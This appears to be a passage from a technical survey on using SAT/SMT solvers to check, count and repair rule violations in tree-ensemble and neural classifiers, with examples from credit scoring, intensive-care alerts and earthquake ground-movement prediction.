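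For Rule B, suppose the method starts from the applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2 and extends the box one value at a time. Every slab it tries within the premise region contains someone whom the classifier rejects, so the box grows to all 27 applicants. A filter based on this box would stop the 11 counterexamples, but also the 16 applicants whom the classifier approves, as the rule requires. A filter based on the three maximal boxes would stop only the counterexamples.

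Sato and colleagues reduce this problem by recording the slabs without counterexamples that they find during the search. They then cut the finished range along the edges of these slabs and discard any piece in which the solver finds no counterexample. This would not help with Rule B, because its range contains no such slabs.

The method was tested on an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 that predicts house prices from seven features. The output is a price rather than a class, but the method works the same way.

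| Rule | Result | Solver calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the living room size is at least 7,000, the price is at least 500,000 | One violation range, later cut into five | 822 | 1,064 |
| The price is above 50,000 | Two violation ranges | 1,097 | 710 |
| The price is below 10,000,000 | Rule holds | 1 | 1.5 |

Proving the last rule took one solver call, while mapping the violations of the other two took around a thousand calls each. Cutting the range for the living-room rule reduced the range's volume by only about a quarter. The range's lower limit for living room size is 6,977, so the filter would even stop some houses that do not meet the rule's premise.

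The running time grew quickly with the size of the ensemble. For the living-room rule, the method did not finish within the 24-hour limit with 260 trees of depth 3 or with 100 trees of depth 5. Sato and colleagues consider it practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5. Coarser settings save time but widen the ranges. For the 50,000 rule with 180 trees, they reduced the time from 23.5 hours to 7.6 hours but nearly tripled the total volume of the ranges.

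Sato and colleagues also considered blocking one combination of paths at a time, which would give an exact filter. They rejected it because 100 trees with two paths each have 2^100 combinations. Most of these match no input, as with Kumar's ensemble, because 100 tests on seven features allow at most about 200 million combinations. But even a small fraction of 200 million would be too many for a loop that calls the solver for each one.

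### Fairness violations by group

Gisolfi enumerated every violating combination of leaves for small forests. He checked a fairness property that forbids very different votes for two people who differ only in protected features, such as race and sex. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the formula contains two copies of the forest, and each satisfying assignment describes a pair of boxes.

He trained forests of ten trees with a depth of 5 on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one forest, he listed every case in which changing only race, sex or both gave at least six more votes for the higher income. These are some of the counts:

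| Groups compared | Forest favours the first | Forest favours the second |
|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 1,386 | 25 |
| White men and Black women | 8,582 | 49 |
| Black men and white women | 1,337 | 106 |
| White women and Black women | 62 | 0 |

The full list of counterexamples shows that the forest favours men over women far more often than the reverse, whereas a single counterexample would have shown only that it can be unfair to someone. The counts refer to pairs of boxes, not people, so they do not show how many women the forest would treat unfairly.

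Gisolfi then used the counterexamples to flag individual predictions. He stored them in a lookup table indexed by active leaves, so the program could check each new prediction with one extra lookup. He tried this with ten forests on 40,700 test records. The number of flagged predictions ranged from 1 to 303 per forest, which was below 1% in every case.

Making all 40,700 predictions took about 35 milliseconds without the lookup and 290 with it. The lookup adds only about six microseconds per prediction, which hardly matters if a person reviews the flagged cases. Unlike the filter built by Sato and colleagues, this table flags only counterexamples, but it requires a complete enumeration.

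### When there are too many to list

If a classifier has twenty features with five values each, a rule that fails on one input in a million has about 95 million counterexamples. A solver that found a thousand per second would need more than a day, and if it added a clause to block each one, the formula would end up with 95 million extra clauses. *Disjoint Partial Enumeration without Blocking Clauses* (2023) notes that the number of blocking clauses can grow exponentially. Its method avoids them by backtracking in a fixed order, so the solver never repeats a finished part of the search. It also shortens each assignment to cover more inputs. The method saves memory, but the list of counterexamples can still be too long.

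Stopping the loop early is a poor way to learn what the counterexamples have in common. Gisolfi warns that the solver does not find them in random order, so the first thousand may be a biased sample. They may all come from one small part of the premise region because the solver happened to start there.

If the engineer only needs to know how many counterexamples there are, a program can count them without listing them. A decision diagram makes this easy. In the toy diagram from the section on Bayesian networks, the nodes d0, d1 and d2 test Debt and lead to "reject" for 3, 2 and 0 of its values. The counts for the nodes above them are sums:

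- Node h0 leads to d0 for PaymentHistory 0 and to d1 for 1 and 2, so its count is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.
- Node h1 leads to d1 for PaymentHistory 0 and to d2 for 1 and 2, so its count is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.
- Under Rule B, the root leads to h0 for Income 1 and to h1 for 2 and 3, so its count is 7 + 2 + 2 = 11.

A single pass through the diagram from the bottom up counts the counterexamples, however many there are. For a CNF formula, this counting problem is called #SAT or model counting, because logicians call a satisfying assignment a model. Many exact counting programs, such as Ganak, turn the formula into a similar structure that is easy to count from. As with blocking clauses, the program has to count distinct inputs and ignore differences in auxiliary variables.

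Building the structure can take far longer than finding one solution. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that counting solutions is #P-hard for binarized networks, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula. They therefore approximate the count. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ, and the result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

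Approximate counting repeatedly cuts the set of solutions roughly in half. The program picks a random subset of the input variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true. About half of the solutions meet this XOR constraint. After enough constraints, few enough solutions remain for a solver to list them all. If 45 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 45 × 2^20, or about 47 million. The program repeats this with new constraints to make a badly wrong estimate unlikely.

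Counting violations in a random sample of inputs is simpler, but the sample, like a test set, can easily miss rare violations altogether. The XOR method can still estimate their number because it searches for violations instead of sampling inputs at random.

Baluta and colleagues applied their tool, NPAQ, to 84 binarized networks with about 6,000 to 51,000 parameters. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Some of these problems concerned small changes to images. Two training methods meant to protect networks against such changes produced networks with more violations than the unprotected ones. A search for a single counterexample would not have revealed this difference.

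The solver that Yang and colleagues built for binarized networks also speeds up counting, since it treats each neuron as one constraint. They ran it on the same 960 problems as before, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. At those settings, if the true count is one million, the estimate will fall between about 556,000 and 1.8 million with at least 80% probability. Within the time limits, their program counted 832 problems, and a separate checker certified 827 of the results. The version that used ordinary clauses counted 663, but the checker certified only 41, because the certificates had to record the values of a huge number of auxiliary variables for every solution. A certificate shows that the program ran correctly, but unlucky random choices can still put the estimate outside the guaranteed range.

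XCount, the tool that Naik and colleagues use to count the sensitive regions of tree ensembles, avoids building one huge diagram for the whole ensemble:

1. It takes two settings of the chosen feature and removes the branches that these settings rule out.
2. It subtracts each tree's output under one setting from its output under the other and adds up the differences in a decision diagram whose ends are numbers.
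3. It marks the ends where the difference is large enough and counts the regions that lead to them.
4. It repeats this for other pairs of settings and combines the results.

As with the overlapping boxes for Rule B, the last step must avoid double counting, because one region can appear under several pairs. Inclusion-exclusion would need up to 2^k − 1 terms for k pairs. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the regions found so far. Before it adds regions from a new pair, it removes any in the sample that the new pair also covers, so that regions covered by several pairs are no more likely to be included than others. If the sample grows too large, it halves the sampling rate. It estimates the number of regions by dividing the final sample size by the final rate.

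Naik and colleagues asked for counts within 10% of the truth with 90% confidence. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it. Large problems remain difficult, and XCount finished fewer than half of those with more than 400 thresholds. An if-then rule involves only one input at a time, so counting its violations should be easier, but Naik and colleagues did not test this.

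### Why a count is not a probability

The toy classifier breaks Rule B for 11 of the 27 applicants in the premise region, or 41%. This would be the probability of a violation among people who meet the premise only if all 27 combinations of values were equally common. Among the past applicants imagined earlier, who all had no debt and a PaymentHistory of at least 1, the probability would be zero.

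Suppose instead that, among the applicants who meet the premise, 20% have Income 1, 10% have PaymentHistory 0 and 10% have some debt. If the three features are independent, the probability of a violation has two parts:

- Applicants with Income 1 are rejected unless they have both a good payment record and no debt, which gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.038.
- Applicants with a higher income are rejected only if they have both a bad payment record and debt, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008.

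The total is 4.6%. But bad payment records and debt are probably correlated. If the same 10% of applicants have both, whatever their income, the classifier rejects exactly those people. The probability then rises to 10%, although the count is 11 in every case.

Baluta and colleagues divide the count by 2^n, where n is the number of input bits, and note that the result is a probability only if all inputs are equally likely. With order encoding, dividing by 2^n would be wrong even then, because some combinations of bits do not describe an input. In the toy example, only 36 of the 128 combinations of the seven literals describe an applicant. Weighted counting, which Baluta and colleagues leave to future work, adds up the probabilities of the solutions instead of counting them. It would require a good estimate of how often each combination of values occurs, which is difficult to get for the rare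 combinations where violations may be found. Some counterexamples may describe applicants who could not exist.

Their results include networks that an attacker has trained to give a chosen class whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. The attack's success rate on test images with the trigger could differ considerably from the rate found by counting over all possible inputs with the trigger.

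Counts of regions approximate probabilities even less well, because regions differ in size. In Rule B's premise region, four of the eight combinations of leaves (50%) lead to a rejection, but 41% of the applicants are rejected. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit-scoring ensemble to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. An ensemble could meet that limit by their count of regions and still be sensitive for most customers, if those customers fall into a few large regions.

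A count of regions also depends on where the thresholds lie, so comparing two ensembles' counts can be misleading. Naik and colleagues avoided this problem when they studied regularization, a training penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. In each comparison, they divided the input space at the thresholds of all four ensembles, so every count used the same regions. The ensembles had nearly the same accuracy, but those trained with a stronger penalty tended to have fewer sensitive regions.

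## Restricting the check to plausible inputs

A solver can return any combination of feature values that the formula allows, including combinations that never occur. For example, a patient's diastolic blood pressure is always lower than their systolic blood pressure. If the formula only limits each reading to its own range, it also allows pairs in which the diastolic reading is higher. The solver may then find violations of a blood pressure rule only among these impossible pairs.

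An engineer can exclude implausible inputs with extra clauses. These clauses can only remove counterexamples, so adding them never invalidates a rule that already holds. If a rule holds only with the clauses, the proof covers fewer inputs, and its value depends on whether the excluded inputs never occur in practice.

### Hand-written constraints

Suppose the bank gives a PaymentHistory of 0 only to people who have defaulted on a large loan and still owe the money, so everyone at that level has a Debt of 2. An expert proposes the rule "if Income is at least 2 and Debt is at most 1, approve". The toy classifier breaks this rule for two of the 12 applicants in the premise region. One has Income 2 and the other has Income 3, and both have PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 1, which cannot occur together under the bank's policy.

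The clause (P≥1) ∨ (D≥2) expresses this policy. The rule's premise makes D≥2 false, so the clause forces P≥1 to be true. This contradicts the "reject" clause ¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(P≥1), and the solver returns UNSAT.

The blood pressure constraint compares two features with each other. An SMT solver accepts the inequality directly. For a SAT solver, the engineer can give both readings the same list of thresholds and add one clause for each threshold t:

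¬(diastolic > t) ∨ (systolic > t)

The diastolic reading can then never be in a higher interval than the systolic one. If both are in the same interval, some pairs of numbers in it are in the right order, so no further clauses are needed.

Gisolfi gives similar examples for census data: a married person must have reached the minimum age for marriage, and someone who has never worked cannot have a managerial occupation. But he thinks listing every such constraint would be difficult. Some dependencies are also only tendencies. For instance, occupation is unevenly distributed between the sexes, but that does not rule out any combination of sex and occupation.

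Impossible values can still reach a classifier. A nurse may enter the two blood pressure readings in the wrong order, or a sensor may fail. The deployed program should therefore test each input against the constraints and reject any that breaks one, so that the proof covers every input the classifier receives.

### Constraints learned from data

A program can also look for constraints in the training records. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) ignore the class and predict each feature value in turn from the other features. They use a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the mandatory clauses and as many of the others as possible, to find short if-then constraints that hold in every record. From six census records, for example, they derive "if Relationship is Husband, then Status is Married". Each constraint becomes one clause.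 Across 62 data sets, the method found an average of about 2,100 constraints per data set and finished within 30 seconds on all but three.

Yu and colleagues developed the method to explain decisions, but one of their experiments shows that it can also make a large difference when checking rules. They tested Anchor, a program that explains a decision by naming a few feature values that are supposed to determine the class. Such an explanation is an if-then rule, so a solver can check it. For boosted trees, an average of 14% of Anchor's explanations were correct over the whole input space, and 73% were correct over the inputs that satisfy the learned constraints. More than two thirds of the incorrect explanations therefore failed only on inputs that the constraints exclude.

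However, a combination missing from the data may still be possible. The same six census records also support "if Education is Masters, then Sex is Female", because both people with a master's degree happen to be women. A check with this constraint would ignore every man with a master's degree.

Larger data sets make such accidents rarer. On records held out from the learning step, the average constraint was about 99% accurate. But the check leaves out any input that breaks even one of the roughly 2,100 constraints, so together they may exclude far more than 1% of real inputs. An engineer can measure this by counting the held-out records that break at least one constraint.

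Yu and colleagues suggest dropping constraints that are not accurate enough on held-out data. They also identify which constraints an explanation depends on, in the same way as shrinking an unsatisfiable core. Doing this after an UNSAT answer to a rule query would leave fewer constraints for an expert to confirm.

### Boxes around the training points

Gisolfi restricts the search to inputs near the training data. Each training point gets a box that extends ζ standard deviations to either side of it in every feature, and the solver may return only inputs that lie in at least one box.

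Suppose that heart rate has a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute and that ζ is 0.25. The box for a patient with a heart rate of 120 then runs from 115 to 125. As with premises joined by "or", each box gets a helper variable. If h1 stands for this patient's box, the clauses for heart rate are:

- ¬h1 ∨ (HR > 115)
- ¬h1 ∨ ¬(HR > 125)

Each of the other features adds two similar clauses, and one long clause requires the input to be in some box. With 837 training points and ten features, this comes to 16,741 clauses plus the ordering clauses, which is not many for a modern solver.

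Gisolfi also describes a simpler version that replaces each box with the cell containing the training point, where a cell is the region between neighbouring tree thresholds. A tree ensemble gives the same class throughout a cell, so this version does little more than run the classifier on its training data.

The boxes' main drawback is that they may cover few new inputs, especially when there are many features. With five independent, normally distributed features and 837 training points, the chance that a new patient falls into any box is at most about 1 in 6,400 for ζ = 0.08 and 1 in 22 for ζ = 0.25. Real vital signs are correlated, which raises the chance, but each additional feature lowers it. Plots can make the coverage look better than it is. Gisolfi plots the boxes for two features at a time, and in places they merge into an almost continuous region. A patient can be inside that region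 for every pair of features and still be outside every box. Counting the held-out records that fall into a box gives a better idea of the coverage.

### Looking for the most plausible counterexample

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for pairs of inputs that differ only in a few sensitive features but get different classes. Earlier tools often returned pairs that looked nothing like real data. On images of handwritten digits, one such pair was two meaningless blobs. Both of the paper's remedies for this problem would also work for threshold rules, which the paper does not cover.

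The first remedy excludes regions that contain no training points. An SMT solver searches for empty boxes defined by only a few features, and the negation of each box becomes a clause in the formula. Varshney and colleagues use up to 1,500 of these clauses, with at most three literals each.

In the second remedy, the solver looks for the counterexample with the highest score. For each feature, the program calculates the share of training points that fall between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. An input's score is the product of the shares for the intervals that contain its values.

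Multiplying the shares assumes that the features are independent, so the score can mislead when they are not. Suppose again that, among applicants who meet the premise of Rule B, 20% have Income 1, 10% have PaymentHistory 0 and 10% have some debt. A counterexample with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and no debt scores 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, and no other counterexample scores higher. But if everyone with PaymentHistory 0 has a Debt of 2, this applicant cannot exist. Varshney and colleagues found that the score is less effective when features depend strongly on each other, which is why they combine it with the clauses.

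The mean distance from the training data to the region around each counterexample was 0.57 with neither remedy, 0.31 with the clauses, 0.26 with the score and 0.17 with both. In more than 86% of cases, the region was closer to the data with both remedies than with neither.

The clauses remove inputs from the search, so an UNSAT answer no longer covers those inputs. The score only changes which counterexample the solver returns, so an UNSAT answer still proves that the rule holds for every input.

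### Bedside alerts labelled by a doctor and a nurse

Gisolfi tried the boxes on a problem from critical care. When a bedside monitor sounds an alert, staff have to decide whether a nurse can deal with it or a physician should come. Calling a physician too late can be fatal, and calling one needlessly takes time away from other patients.

The data came from intensive care and step-down units at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and included heart rate, respiratory rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. A doctor and a nurse each rated the severity of the same events from 1 to 4. Gisolfi counted 3 and 4 as high severity. In his group's experience, experts disagree on about 30% of such cases.

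He trained one random forest on the doctor's labels and one on the nurse's, using the same 837 samples and the same features. Each forest had 10 trees, with a maximum depth of 10 and at least 10 samples per leaf. Their overall detection rates were similar. The nurse-label forest caught more of the severe events when few false alarms were allowed, but it was less likely to signal a need for help in less obvious cases.

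He then wrote six rules, each of which requires a high-severity alert in a situation that no clinician would want the forest to miss. Neither forest satisfied any of the rules when the inputs were unrestricted. He repeated the checks with boxes of 0.08 and 0.25 standard deviations, and for each rule he looked for the highest decision threshold at which it held.

In these forests, a leaf votes for an alert if the share of its training samples with a high-severity label is at least the threshold. Suppose a patient reaches leaves with shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 in a forest of three trees. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first tree votes for an alert, so the forest raises no alert. At 0.4, two trees do, so the forest raises one. Lowering the threshold can add votes but never remove any, so a rule that holds at one threshold also holds at every lower one.

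| Raise a high-severity alert if | Doctor's labels, 0.08 | Doctor's labels, 0.25 | Nurse's labels, 0.08 | Nurse's labels, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blood oxygen is at most 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 2. Heart rate is at most 20 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3. Heart rate is above 130 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4. Respiratory rate is above 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5. Blood oxygen is at most 85% and respiratory rate is above 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
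| 6. Diastolic pressure is above 100 and systolic pressure is above 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Gisolfi's list of rules, the third is "at most 130", but in both his figure and his discussion it is above 130. As listed, the rule would require an alert for almost every patient with a normal heart rate, so "at most" must be a misprint.

At a threshold of 0.5, the nurse-label forest satisfies rules 2, 3 and 5 in the smaller boxes, but only rules 2 and 3 in the larger ones. The doctor-label forest satisfies only rule 2 in both. Rule 2 may hold vacuously in the smaller boxes, because Gisolfi's plot of them does not seem to include any heart rate as low as 20. If so, the doctor-label forest satisfies none of the rules that apply to any input in those boxes.

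The forests differ most on rule 3. Gisolfi suggests that the nurse may have treated a heart rate above 130 as a sign of a severe event, while the doctor used a higher limit or considered the patient's overall condition. He also notes that the checks compare the forests, not the clinicians' opinions. With only one forest for each set of labels, part of the difference could be due to chance in training.

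### The cost of a lower threshold

The table shows that a threshold of 0.27 would make the nurse-label forest satisfy all of the first five rules in the smaller boxes. But a leaf would then vote for an alert even if the nurse had rated almost three quarters of its samples as low severity. False alarms would therefore become more common, including for patients whom none of the rules describe, because the same threshold applies to everyone.

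At a threshold of 0, every leaf votes for an alert, so the forest raises one for every patient and satisfies any rule that requires an alert. Such a forest is useless because its output doesn't depend on the patient. Both forests satisfy rule 6 only by alerting for every patient, and the doctor-label forest satisfies rule 1 only this way too.

Gisolfi marks the highest threshold that satisfies each rule on a curve of the share of severe events detected against the false alarm rate. Clinicians can then decide which rules are essential and choose the highest threshold that satisfies them all. If they decide that a rule would cause too many false alarms, they may accept some violations of it. He tested 50 thresholds, but a binary search would need at most six queries per rule and box size.

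### Whether to search only near the data

Gisolfi argues that a forest can be expected to work well only on inputs like those it learned from. Far from the data, its output depends on how a few distant splits happen to extend. If a rule has to hold there too, often the only way to satisfy it is to raise an alert for everyone, even though the forest was meant to reduce false alarms. He therefore considers adherence near the data more useful than adherence everywhere.

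The argument against restricting the check is that rare inputs can still occur. Experts write rules such as "blood oxygen is at most 75%" for extreme cases, and a sample of 837 probably contains few of them. Searching only near the sample can therefore exclude the patients the rule is meant to protect, as seems to have happened with rule 2. Kumar, whose earthquake classifiers broke rules where data were sparse, calls data-aware verification "a middle ground".

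Gisolfi acknowledges much of this, describing training data as only "a projection" of reality and warning that even an imperceptible change in the size of the boxes can change the verdict. When the boxes grew, rule 5's highest threshold for the nurse-label forest fell from 0.50 to 0.18.

It makes sense to treat impossible inputs and unfamiliar ones differently. The check can safely exclude a diastolic pressure above the systolic one if the deployed program refuses such readings. But if it excludes patients because nobody similar is in the training data, the rule goes unchecked for people the classifier may still be used on. An engineer can therefore run the check with only the hand-written constraints first, and restrict it to the boxes if the rule fails. The second check supplements the first by showing whether the violations extend to patients like those in the training data.

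If the bank or hospital still wants to use a classifier that passes only the restricted check, the program can compare each new input with the boxes and, if none contains it, attach a warning to the prediction that no guarantee applies. A clinician then decides how much to rely on the prediction. This takes a few thousand comparisons per patient, which a computer does almost instantly. Gisolfi also suggests removing the boxes in which the solver finds violations. The rule then holds in all the remaining boxes, and predictions for patients in the removed ones also come with a warning.

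The warnings help only if they are fairly rare. In the example with five independent features, more than 95% of new patients would trigger a warning even with the larger boxes, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Gisolfi instead puts a box around the new patient's readings and checks the rules there immediately, which leaves the earlier proofs intact. Comparing the forest's output with the rules is enough to check the exact readings, but checking the box also shows whether a small measurement error could lead to a violation.

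## Repairing a classifier that breaks its rules

When a classifier breaks a rule, an expert first has to decide whether the rule or the classifier is wrong. If the classifier is wrong, an engineer can retrain it, edit it, or override its output wherever the rule applies. Some of these repairs guarantee that the output follows the rule, but others only make violations rarer, so the engineer has to check again afterwards. Kumar's earthquake study follows this process, with a check before and after retraining.

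### Four requirements on earthquake predictions

An earthquake can make loose, wet soil behave like a liquid, and the ground above it may then slide sideways towards a riverbank or another free face. Engineers call this lateral spreading. Kumar's data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and at 42% of them the ground moved by more than 30 centimetres. Each site has four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope of the ground and the strength of the shaking, measured in g. Kumar set four requirements:

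- **Groundwater:** if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, predict no movement.
- **Shaking:** if the other features stay the same, stronger shaking never lowers the score for movement.
- **Distance:** if the nearest free face is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the shaking is below 0.35 g, predict no movement.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

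The shaking requirement is a monotonicity requirement, which compares two inputs. The other three are if-then rules. Kumar checked them on boosted trees from XGBoost and on explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up values from lookup tables.

| Classifier | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | 82.5% |
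| XGBoost, monotone in all but slope | Breaks | Follows | Breaks | Breaks | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | Breaks | Follows | Breaks | Breaks | 70.5% |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | Breaks | Follows | Follows | Follows | 67.2% |

In one counterexample to the groundwater rule, the water is 5.65 metres deep and the unconstrained XGBoost classifier predicts a 91% probability of movement. Kumar analysed this prediction with SHAP, a popular method that divides a score among the features. The contributions were +1.67 from distance, +0.61 from shaking, +0.52 from slope and −0.12 from groundwater. He points out that groundwater has the smallest contribution, so an engineer who looked only at the largest ones would find the prediction reasonable. The small contribution also helps to explain the violation, because deep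 groundwater should have outweighed the other three features but hardly affected the score.

### Why monotone training does not enforce a threshold

XGBoost and EBMs both let an engineer require that the score only rises, or only falls, as a feature increases. In Kumar's second classifier, deeper groundwater can only lower the score, but the classifier still breaks the groundwater rule. The constraint fixes only the direction of the effect, so the score may still be positive at 5 metres. For example, a score of 3 − 0.4 × depth falls steadily but reaches zero only at 7.5 metres. In Kumar's counterexample, the groundwater is 5.014 metres deep, but a free face only 11 metres away raises the score by more than the deep water lowers it.

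Monotone training can still help with threshold rules. The EBM with all four constraints follows the distance and flat-ground rules, perhaps because its score at a remote site with weak shaking cannot exceed its score at an otherwise identical site that is nearer to a free face and shakes harder. Training data from the nearer sites can then keep the score low at remote sites with weak shaking, where there are hardly any data. But XGBoost with similar constraints on distance and shaking broke both rules, so the engineer still has to check the trained model against them.

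A solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one, so its score may understate how far the classifier breaks the rule. Kumar describes the last EBM as breaking the groundwater rule by a thin margin because the counterexample has a score of only 0.012, a probability of 50.3%. That counterexample has a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, but the check allowed slopes up to 10.5% and shaking up to 0.57 g. The classifier is monotone in every feature, so evaluating it at the worst corner of the premise region would give the maximum margin, which could be much larger.

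The same caution applies to the unconstrained XGBoost classifier, which broke the groundwater rule at all seven thresholds that Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres. A site with groundwater deeper than 6 metres also meets the premise at every lower threshold, so the violation at 6 metres implies the other six. The scores of the seven counterexamples range from 0.045 to 1.405 in no clear order. The site with groundwater at 5.65 metres scores 2.31, higher than any of them, and breaks the rule at every threshold except 6 metres. To learn how badly a classifier breaks a rule, an engineer should search for the highest score in the premise region, as Veritas does.

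### The solver against a grid of 1.6 billion points

Kumar also used a uniform grid of 200 values per feature to test whether the unconstrained XGBoost classifier follows the distance rule. Checking the grid's 1.6 billion points took 184 seconds and found no violation, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

Only 32.64 million of the grid points, about 2%, meet the rule's premise. The violations lie at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres, on slopes below 0.05%. The grid's distances are about 16.5 metres apart, and the first one beyond 2.5 kilometres is 2.513, so the grid misses every violation.

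This comparison understates how well testing can work, because software testers routinely try values just inside a boundary, where these violations are. Setting the distance to 2.501 kilometres and keeping the grid's values for the other features gives 680,000 points that meet the premise, which would take less than a tenth of a second to test at the grid's speed. These points include sites with no slope, so testing them would find the violation unless it also depends on a very narrow range of groundwater depths.

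With a solver, nobody has to guess where to look for violations. The unconstrained EBM, for instance, breaks the flat-ground rule at a site 2.72 kilometres from a free face, well inside the boundary. Testing a uniform grid of points, however fine, could not have replaced the UNSAT answers for the EBM with four constraints, although the worst-corner argument could have, because that classifier is monotone.

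An expert may also decide that a strip five metres wide does not matter. If the strip contains all the violations, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.505 kilometres would make the rule hold, and one more query would confirm this.

### Monotonicity queries

Kumar checks the shaking requirement directly by putting two copies of the classifier into one formula. The solver searches for two sites that differ only in shaking, where the site with stronger shaking has the lower score. This check is stricter than one on the predicted class, because a small fall in the score counts as a violation even if the predicted class stays the same.

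Stepka and colleagues instead check the class, and they accept a change in either direction. They fix some of the features and use three copies of the classifier, with increasing values of the feature under test. The solver first searches for the classes "reject, approve, reject" and then for "approve, reject, approve". If neither exists, the class changes at most once as the feature increases. The three values need not be adjacent, because checking only adjacent values would miss violations such as "reject, approve, approve, reject".

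The example tests the feature Assets and fixes five others to describe a debt-free applicant with a high Worth, a mid-income job, steady employment and a very good repayment record. Seven of the ten loan networks passed. BN4, which followed more if-then rules than any other network, was one of the three that failed.

The printed algorithm needs a correction before anyone uses it. It never requires the remaining features to be equal across the three copies. Without that condition, the toy loan classifier would fail a check on Income even though it is monotone:

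| Copy | Income | PaymentHistory | Debt | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Reject |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Reject |

The class flips twice here because PaymentHistory and Debt change, not because of Income. The easiest fix is to use the same literals for PaymentHistory and Debt in all three copies, which needs no extra clauses. The example with Assets leaves five of the eleven features free. If the program matches the printed algorithm, the three failures may be false alarms. The seven passes are valid either way, because the missing condition only adds combinations for the solver to search.

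Their Definition 4 also mistakenly defines a classifier as monotone in a feature if the class is both non-decreasing and non-increasing in that feature, which is true only if the class never changes with it. The condition should be "either non-decreasing or non-increasing", as in the query itself.

Even the corrected query may pass a classifier that a bank doesn't want. Suppose a classifier approves people without debt if their Income is at least 2, and people with debt if their Income is at most 1. For every applicant, the class changes only once as Income rises, so the classifier passes. But a higher income helps applicants without debt and hurts those with debt. If the bank expects a higher income to help everyone, the query needs only two copies of the classifier. The solver then looks for an applicant whom the classifier approves at a lower income and rejects at a higher one.

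Checking each tree separately took Kumar 0.6 seconds instead of 480. This method suits ensembles trained with monotone constraints, because XGBoost enforces the constraint inside every tree. In an unconstrained ensemble, some tree will probably fail the check, and the engineer then needs the slower query to find out whether the other trees compensate. For EBMs, Kumar reads the lookup tables directly. The unconstrained EBM's table for shaking has 272 segments where the score falls. The tables for pairs of features could offset these falls, so this table alone does not prove a violation, but he also found falling scores in 116 of 120 sampled profiles for unconstrained EBMs.

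### Which repairs need a new check

| Repair | Does the classifier then follow the rule? | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Train with monotone constraints | Not necessarily, if the rule has a threshold | Every if-then rule |
| Add counterexamples to the training data | Not necessarily | Every requirement |
| Alternate training and solving until the answer is UNSAT | Yes, if the process ends | Requirements left out of the loop |
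| Relabel the parts of leaves inside the premise region | Yes | Monotonicity and conflicting rules |
| Override the output inside the premise region | Yes | Monotonicity and conflicting rules |

### Retraining on counterexamples

The obvious repair is to label each counterexample with the class the rule requires, add it to the training data and train again. Kumar suggests retraining of this kind, as do Stepka and colleagues, but neither has tried it. Training treats the added counterexamples like any other records, so the classifier may still misclassify some of them or break the rule elsewhere.

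In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) tested a related method on neural networks for six tasks, including credit rating and heart disease. Several organisations trained each network together without sharing their data. All the requirements concerned monotonicity; for example, a larger loan must not improve a credit rating. After ordinary training, the networks broke at least one requirement on 7% to 87% of the input space, depending on the task.

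In the counterexample method, a central server samples the input space, keeps the points where the score moves most strongly in the wrong direction, and searches around them for worse ones. It sends these points to the organisations, which penalise violations there during training. With this penalty, violations covered less than 0.2% of the input space, with 95% confidence for each network. The networks' AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed about the same.

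Yet none of these networks passed verification on any requirement. The search found real counterexamples for 63% of the requirements, and the verifier timed out on the rest after 30 seconds each. Networks that are monotone by design passed every check and had a similar AUC. In these networks, the weights on a monotone feature all have the required sign and the weights in later layers are never negative, so no weights that meet these constraints can break the requirement.

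*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to build monotonicity into a network instead of checking for it after training. Checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, which makes it roughly as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

Retraining gives a guarantee only if it continues until a verifier finds no counterexample. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, do this for classifiers that add up the values of many small logical rules. In their example, the classifier looks for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, and using more background threads must never make a page less suspicious. One round works as follows:

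1. The verifier finds two pages that differ only in their number of threads, 1 and 3, where the page with 1 thread gets the higher score.
2. One logical rule applies to each page, so the scores are the values R1 and R2 of those rules.
3. The program adds the constraint R1 ≤ R2 and trains for one more pass over the data while enforcing it.
4. The verifier checks the new classifier.

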